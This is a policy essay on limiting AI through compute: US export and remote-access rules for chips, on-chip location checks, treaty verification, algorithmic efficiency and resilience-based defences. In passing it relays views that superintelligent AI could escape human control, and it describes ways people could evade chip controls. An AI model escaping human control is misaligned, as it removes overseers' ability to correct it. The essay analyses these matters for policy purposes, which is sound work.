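The largest Chinese training runs are smaller than the largest American ones, as expected if the controls have reduced the compute available to Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26, or 25 times as much. The gap is smaller for other American models, such as GPT-5, which used only about three times as much as the largest Chinese runs, according to a more speculative Epoch AI estimate.

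The controls are probably part of the reason Chinese companies train with less compute than American ones. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. But American companies were already well ahead in October 2022, and they have since raised far more capital than their Chinese competitors. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could do a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in about two months, so the biggest firms may have enough chips for a larger run but be using them to serve customers or run experiments. The estimates are also uncertain, since most developers no longer publish their training compute.

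The comparison is partly evidence against the first premise. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by well under a year on most measures, despite this difference in compute. Published research and distillation probably explain some of that. Large compute seems to be necessary for reaching a new level of ability first, but much less necessary for matching it several months later.

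### The remote access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia. The chip stays in a data centre near Johor, while the customer sends data and instructions over the internet and downloads the trained model's weights. Because the weights are a file, the customer gets what it wanted from the chip without importing it.

BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). After the October 2023 rule blocked sales to Chinese companies anywhere, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

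The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies based in Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. In H100s the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

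At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. They would need about two years to match the largest Chinese training run so far and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit rules out frontier training but allows fine-tuning and the training of fairly small models. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy in a year without a licence.

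Several provisions deal with obvious ways round the limit:

- The count covers separate data centres that share work "as a unified whole", so a provider can't divide a large cluster into small ones on paper.
- It includes intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule reaches a customer that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.
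- A supplier has to collect evidence of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.
- A data centre that takes on Chinese customers later needs a licence at that point, even if it acquired its chips lawfully.

Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

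BIS also began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, bringing the number of countries under this rule to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

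The day after BIS released the rule, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the Chinese commerce ministry had promised countermeasures. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. Both forecasts could be correct. If Jefferies is even roughly right, sales to the affected data centres were many times larger than the licensed H200 trade.

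The National Law Review notes that the rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of eight unconnected providers and have enough chips in total for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. It would struggle to use them for one run, since training chips must exchange data constantly and linking the sites could bring them under the combined limit, but it could easily use them to serve customers or run separate experiments.

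The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, because Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. BIS also claims that rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to challenge them in court.

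When customers use chips remotely, officials can no longer tell from a chip's location who is using it, so they depend on data centres to identify their customers. But a provider can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas nobody can get back an H200 that has been sold to a company in Shenzhen. For that reason, some analysts have argued that Washington should prefer Chinese companies to rent compute rather than buy chips. BIS will grant or refuse the new licences case by case, which would in principle allow this preference.

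### Controls built into chips

If paperwork can't show where a chip is, the chip might be able to prove it. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

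If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it on another machine, or disconnects the chip, although a chip that stops responding gives an inspector a reason to visit.

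The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Congress was still considering the bill in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that lets customers check where their chips are, but made it optional.

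Sastry and colleagues describe stronger measures. Designers could limit each chip to fast connections with a fixed number of others, which would make very large clusters inefficient. The A800 and H800 were crude versions of this idea, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that skilled engineers can partly overcome such limits. Chips could also require a digital licence that expires, so that a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. Or they could be designed so that a very large training run cannot start until several parties, perhaps several governments, have each supplied a key.

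Chips that can be controlled remotely alarm buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. That comparison is reasonable for a mechanism that disables chips, which would be an attractive target for hackers and foreign intelligence services. It applies less to location checks, which reveal roughly where a chip is without accessing the data it processes.

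### Verifying a training run

One government can impose export controls on its own, but rival governments that agreed to limit training would need a way to check each other. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to repeat small parts of its declared training runs to show that each fingerprint came from one of them.

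Sampling makes this less laborious than it sounds. Suppose a country has declared 600,000 chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, or 4.8 percent, for a forbidden run. The chance that inspectors who check n random chips will find at least one of these is:

1 − (1 − 0.048)^n

With 60 chips it is about 95 percent. The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list, but chips that a country smuggled in or made without declaring them would not be on it.

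Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks the hardest problem is verifying compliance without revealing sensitive information. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its compute, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

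His central claim is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A government that fears spying discloses less. The other side is then less sure of compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because a government could later use a better model to work out things nobody meant to reveal from records that look harmless today.

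Daley takes his evidence from nuclear history. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

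Daley proposes what he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected and kept. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers use to prove that a statement is true without revealing why, offer a partial model. Daley concedes that nobody has shown that this would work across a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. He also wants joint testing to begin before governments have fixed positions, as it did for the nuclear test ban, where scientists spent two decades developing the methods.

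His argument is persuasive about rival great powers, though he admits it assumes both want some agreement. It applies much less to a government regulating its own companies, because the government can already compel disclosure and the secrets stay in the country. In both cases, inspectors need to detect a forbidden run early, since Daley notes that they can no longer prevent anything once someone has copied the finished model.

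### Objections and safeguards

Chatham House argues that chips are a poor chokepoint for AI because smuggling is reportedly widespread and shortages are pushing developers, such as DeepSeek, to do more with less hardware. But it accepts that the controls have limited the compute available to Chinese companies, and Epoch AI's estimates support that. Its complaint about inconsistency is stronger, because Washington tightened, suspended, relaxed and tightened its rules again within two years, and its allies' chip companies had to plan around each change. Chatham House recommends combining several layers of control, including limits on who can use advanced models through the cloud.

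A rival supply chain would do more lasting damage. Every restriction gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and if China made enough of its own chips, it would be out of reach of American rules. Nvidia used this argument for years to support selling to China. The H200 episode weakens it. Beijing held the chips back even when it could have had them, which suggests that China would be building its own industry whatever Washington did. American controls have probably still strengthened that resolve.

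The remaining objections would apply even if the controls worked perfectly. Records of who uses how much compute, and for what, could expose personal data and trade secrets. A government that can decide who gets compute holds power over an increasingly important part of the economy, and could use it against political opponents or to protect favoured companies. The few firms that already own the most chips might also find it easier to comply than newcomers.

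Sastry and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about which controls are desirable, propose five safeguards. Regulators should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and should develop and use methods that protect privacy. They should control compute only where acting after the harm would be too late, regularly review which chips they control, and build in legal protections against abuse.

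The remote access rule meets some of these better than others. Its threshold and its exemption for recommendation systems spare much ordinary business. But the threshold is fixed while chips keep getting faster, so without revision it will gradually reach smaller customers. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed it today, as do only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The rule is weakest on legal protection. BIS has not said what factors will decide a case-by-case application, or what happens to a data centre that applies and doesn't get a licence within the 90 days. The majority in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules of the 1990s partly because they left officials the same kind of discretion.

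## How progress in efficiency weakens limits on compute

The American remote access rule lets a Chinese company rent about 758 H100s abroad without a licence. That limit is useful only while training a dangerous model takes far more compute than 758 H100s can supply. The broader case for controlling chips also depends on dangerous models needing a lot of compute, but falling training costs weaken that premise. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

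### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, take this example as their starting point. They trace the fall in cost to two causes. Chips improve, and between 2006 and 2021 the number of operations that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Training methods improve too, so that fewer operations give the same performance. If h converts dollars into operations and a converts operations into performance, a developer who invests i dollars gets:

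performance = a(h(i))

As efficiency improves over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. This is the *access effect*. There is also a *performance effect*, in which a given sum buys more performance, which also benefits the biggest spenders.

Suppose an ability, which Pilz and colleagues call Capability X, appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A company that spends heavily to lead the field reaches it first. A firm with a moderate budget follows later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the leading company's budget buys something much better than Capability X. Abilities spread while the leader stays ahead, so new dangers tend to appear first in a few large companies that a government can find and question.

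The leader's advantage shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so smaller developers have had time to catch up. Similarly, if a weaker model is capable enough to cause a disaster, someone else's better model may not prevent it. Pilz and colleagues think that leaders could use stronger models to find software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them, but they doubt that this approach works everywhere. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

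The paper's curves are conceptual, with no measured slopes, and it relaxes several of its own assumptions. The largest companies have raised their spending faster than others and stopped publishing their best methods, which widens their lead. The simple version of the framework also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. That assumption fails for open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by less than a year. The framework is therefore a better guide to who can train an advanced model than to who can use one.

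### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The estimate is based on more than 200 results on two collections of text, so it is weak evidence about skills such as programming.

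Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests of many kinds. Much as CAISI did, they gave each model an ability score and each test a difficulty. They then assumed that ability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168 over three generations of LLaMA. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. This is equivalent to multiplying the compute by:

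e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The result depends heavily on k. It is a factor of about 4 a year with the value from LLaMA 2 and about 20 with the value from LLaMA 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9.

Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, gives a personal best guess of 10 times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and he says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than it found. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates. It was published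 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's estimate tracks the model trained with the least compute so far to reach each level of ability, and averages the trends using subjective weights.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a limit lasts. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today comes within reach of a budget of B FLOP after:

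years = ln(10^26 ÷ B) ÷ ln g

The table applies this to several budgets, with the same assumptions about H100s as before.

| Budget | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (the largest Chinese runs so far) | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 758 H100s for 100 days | 3.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
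| 16 H100s for 100 days | 6.8 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| One H100 for 100 days | 9.4 years | 5.7 years | 4.5 years |

The bottom rows are the least reliable, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it measures between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. According to Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Someone with 16 chips would therefore gain less than the averages imply.

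If growing compute budgets produce most of the measured progress in algorithms, a government that capped compute would also slow that progress, and its cap would stay effective for longer than the table shows. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the results for 10^23 are extrapolations. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which Ho thinks matter a great deal. Some of the best training data now comes from stronger models, through distillation and similar methods, so a follower can get it only after a leader has built the stronger model. This is another reason to expect slower progress under a cap that binds everyone.

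### Running a model at home

Epoch AI has also measured how long the best performance takes to reach consumer hardware. According to a copy of its analysis that Longterm Wiki retrieved in March 2026, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a leading gaming chip that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. These models had at most 40 billion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up at most 20 gigabytes and fit in the chip's 32 gigabytes of memory.

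Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Mozilla found that the best one-chip model scores far below the frontier on a general index, which is consistent with the lag because the frontier has also advanced in the meantime.

This does not mean that someone with a gaming computer can train such a model. Companies with large clusters trained these models and then published the weights. According to the table, a single H100, which is much faster than a gaming chip at this work, needs four to ten years to catch up with today's frontier. Capabilities reach home computers within a year only as long as someone with a large cluster publishes the weights.

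*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of renting a model with a given level of test performance has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Competition and better chips explain part of this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the 2025 paper's estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about 3 a year, close to the 2024 figure for training.

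### Training spread over many sites

Inspectors can find large training runs because most have taken place in large buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways this could change. A big company could split one run among its own data centres, or many people could pool their computers over the internet.

The first mainly gets around the shortage of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first. A government could still fairly easily regulate a company that trained this way, because the sites would be large and linked by dedicated fibre cables.

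Computers pooled over the internet would be much harder to regulate, and slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training models on them. The chips in an ordinary training run combine their results after every small batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. A method called DiLoCo lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the groups combine their results, which cuts the traffic 500-fold with little loss of quality. The loss of quality grows with the number of groups, and a naive extrapolation suggests that training with 10,000 groups would take six times as many operations as training at one central site.

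By the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because organisers would have to find enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run in 100 days. Epoch AI thinks today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

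Volunteers don't have to train at the largest scales to matter for regulation. If they can train at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, rules on data centres can't stop anyone from training at that scale, and the efficiency of algorithms determines what a run of that size can produce.

### Buying ability by running a model longer

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in late 2024. These models write out intermediate steps, try alternatives and check them before answering. Letting them work longer often improves the answer. This approach, known as *inference scaling*, uses extra compute after training, when someone uses the model.

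A training threshold doesn't cover this compute. By the usual rule of thumb, generating one token takes about two operations for each weight in use, a third of what training takes. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights at a time, so an answer that takes a million tokens of reasoning requires:

2 × 104 billion × 1 million ≈ 2 × 10^17 operations

That is about one part in 500 million of 10^26. Two models on the same side of a legal threshold can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much compute their users devote to each question.

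Long reasoning still needs chips, and more of them than the number of operations alone would require, because memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can generate text. A limit on chips, such as the one in the remote access rule, restricts this use as well as training. If a model's ability comes to depend more on compute at the time of use, stolen or published weights will be less useful to someone with few chips.

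Whether this protects anyone depends on how much compute the harmful task takes. In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter accepted that today's tasks cost so little that the price of inference would hardly matter if any of them were catastrophic, but added that models are still far from that point. AISI's simulated attacks were long tasks, yet they cost no more than about $85 an attempt. A research programme that needs thousands of copies working for months would cost far more.

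Rules that rate chips by arithmetic speed alone understate how quickly the capacity to run models on long, multi-step tasks is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure takes account of memory and the connections between chips, which the American total processing performance (TPP) measure leaves out.

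### From chips back to ideas

A limit on compute keeps an ability out of reach only while the ability requires more compute than the limit allows, and algorithmic progress lowers that requirement. A government that wants the limit to last must either keep tightening it, until it covers computers that people have at home, or slow algorithmic progress. Slowing progress means controlling ideas, which people can copy as easily as they copied PGP.

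Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept this conclusion and propose a draft treaty based on it. They belong to MIRI's technical governance team and think that AI much smarter than people at every mental task would probably escape human control. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

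Under the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit would at first enforce the upper threshold well. The same chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the lower threshold would depend on people obeying the law. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, after about 2.6 years these chips could do in 100 days what takes 10^24 FLOP now.

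Besides this steady decline, Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. They also worry that an approach quite unlike present AI might need far less compute from the start.

Their draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs;
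- methods for training on scattered chips or for evading the thresholds;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. An international body would decide which restricted topics may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Governments could check on each other by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in certain organisations.

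Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An intelligence service could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

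They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as unavoidable if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. To the objection that tracking chips and scientists would help authoritarian governments, they reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of a superintelligence with between one and ten people. This reply depends on the belief that superintelligence is near, so a reader who thinks it is decades away has much less reason to accept the surveillance now. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and propose to build up to one in stages, starting with measures that increase transparency.

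Two precedents for restricting research on more efficient training are discouraging. The "born secret" doctrine didn't stop physicists at Livermore from designing a bomb from open literature, and the export rules on cryptography slowed the general use of encryption but didn't keep it from determined users. In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching a branch of computer science would also face the *Bernstein* majority's objections, and it would restrict much more speech than the encryption rules did. Commercial demand did much to end those rules, and the pressure to relax restrictions on training research would be at least as strong, because a method that halves the cost of training is worth a great deal to every AI company.

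The comparison with encryption favours the draft in one respect. Anyone with a home computer could use PGP, whereas a better training method is of little use without chips. Research restrictions could therefore still help despite some leaks, as long as the chip limits held. But each leak would be irreversible and would bring those limits closer to failing for everyone.

The rate of progress is also uncertain over the period Scher and colleagues consider, which may be decades. A threefold gain every year for twenty years would multiply to about 3.5 billion, and one H100 could then match a 10^24-operation training run in less than a second. That is hardly believable, so the trend must slow at some point, perhaps long before then. Nobody knows how far efficiency can improve, but Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests a lot of room for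 improvement.

### How long the delay lasts

On these figures, compute control delays but doesn't prevent the spread of the ability to train a given model. A country or company held to a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about one to two years behind them. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year widens that range to between seven months and a little over three years. The delay would be roughly two to three years for a customer held to 758 H100s, and perhaps three to seven years or longer for a small group with 16 chips. If a developer publishes equivalent weights, the delay for anyone who only wants to use the model shrinks to the open-weight lag, which is under a year.

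Smuggled chips would shorten these delays, while a worldwide cap would probably lengthen them by slowing the leaders whose models and discoveries the followers use. The delay also starts again with each new ability, because the largest developers normally reach it first. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require those developers to use the delay to look for dangerous abilities and report what they find. They add that if a model let one person do great harm, or if nobody could control it, oversight of compute and defensive measures might both be inadequate, and governments may need moratoria on specific areas of research.

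## Controls and defences closer to the harm

Before a capable model causes serious damage, someone usually has to turn it on a target, the attempt has to succeed, and the damage has to spread. Governments and companies can act at each step, even after the weights are public. Some researchers would put most of the effort into these later defences, because keeping weights private usually provides months of delay and limiting chips provides a few years.

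### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it. Their argument about misuse has five premises:

1. Whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which a model often can't see.
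2. Safeguards inside a model will therefore block legitimate work or fail against determined attackers.
3. The knowledge needed to train capable models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so stopping their spread would take ever more intrusive measures.
4. A society that relies on those measures is badly exposed when they fail.
5. Defences nearer the target work whatever tools the attacker uses, and AI can strengthen them.

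"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that policy should favour resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, over nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open weights.

Their example for the first two premises is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a criminal from a marketing department, but spam filters, browser warnings and staff training protect against phishing regardless of who requested the email. The example works well for everyday skills such as writing and programming. It fits biology less well, since few people have a legitimate need for detailed knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, and developers can leave some of that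 knowledge out of the training data.

The third premise is only partly right. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. That is nearly true for someone running one copy of a downloaded model, but a company training a frontier model or running thousands of copies needs chips that very few firms can make.

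The fourth premise draws on computer worms, which spread rapidly in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. If most applications depended on two or three approved models, a flaw in one of them could expose all its users. This is a good reason not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but a weaker reason to give it up, since a government can restrict chips and pay for better defences at the same time.

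For the last premise, the follow-up cites fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted them, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's rough early years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also concede that their argument for slow economic change doesn't apply here, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool.

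### Replies from the other side

Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, set out the opposing case in a 2025 paper. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes their programme against terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and developers would build in safeguards. (For rival great powers the three propose deterrence, with each state prepared to sabotage another's bid for dominance.)

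Advocates of strict nonproliferation mainly cite the size of the possible loss. They argue that some people would certainly attempt a massacre if AI made one much easier, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one success could kill millions. Defenders of software have learned from thousands of failed and successful attacks, but a society can't learn to handle engineered pandemics that way. Toner accepts all of this but rejects the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the only remedy.

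Another reply concerns AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and say that three of them, which include early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes open model releases and wide access, which they acknowledge might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course, but open releases are much harder to reverse than they suggest, because nobody can recall downloaded models.

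### Adaptation buffers

Toner's alternative is based on a distinction between two possible policy targets. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models can do at the time. A *fixed-capability target* is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Limits on chips can affect who builds the largest clusters, but any given ability gets cheaper to reproduce, and the limits can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

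She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch enrichment plants, but eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

Since the ability will spread, she proposes to use the time before it does, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*:

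buffer = date when the ability is widely available − date when people can clearly foresee it

A defence will be ready if it takes less time to prepare than the buffer lasts. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting it earlier. Toner supports limited delays, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private, and regards trials that measure how much AI helps novices as forecasting.

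Forecasting matters a great deal because open models trail closed ones by less than a year, and many defences take longer than that to put in place. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, since OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of meaningful help. One of the defences she lists is DNA screening, and the revised American screening policy will take full effect 29 months after President Trump ordered it. If the buffer lasts only as long as the lag between closed and open models, it will end more than a year and a half before the policy takes full effect.

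*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could use the time to adapt, which means reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a system, the system spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Controls on models and chips act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three.

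Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or riskier, for example by keeping staff contact details private. *Defence* makes it less likely to succeed, for example by letting very few employees open sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. For example, if the company had planted false documents on its servers, a foreign buyer couldn't trust the stolen files.

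Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, put them into practice and measure the results. A society can fail to act even when some people understand a risk and know how to reduce it. Measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than tobacco did.

### What an attacker still needs

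How much these defences can do depends on what a person with a capable model still lacks.

| Harm | What is still needed | Who can refuse or interrupt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Materials, equipment, practical skill | Suppliers, laboratories, health agencies | The damage can outrun the response |
| Cyberattack | A flaw in the target's systems | The target and its software suppliers | Repairs are slow |
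| Fraud and persuasion | Accounts, an audience and, for fraud, a way to receive money | Platforms, banks, phone companies | Persuasion needs no payment |
| Automated AI research | Chips for many copies and experiments | Chip sellers, cloud companies, governments | No limit on those who own the chips |

The remaining steps are most substantial in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan propose supplementing DNA screening by tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts try to get round the controls. Toner suggests faster outbreak detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens.

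Narayanan and Kapoor say that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism with AI. It will, but perhaps not well enough. As a rough model:

expected successes = attempts × chance of getting the materials × chance of having the skill

Suppose one person in ten who tries to get the materials succeeds. If AI made the necessary skill five times as common, suppliers would have to cut that chance to one in fifty to keep the danger the same. The model treats materials and skill as independent, but a skilled person would probably also be better at getting materials, which would make the suppliers' task harder.

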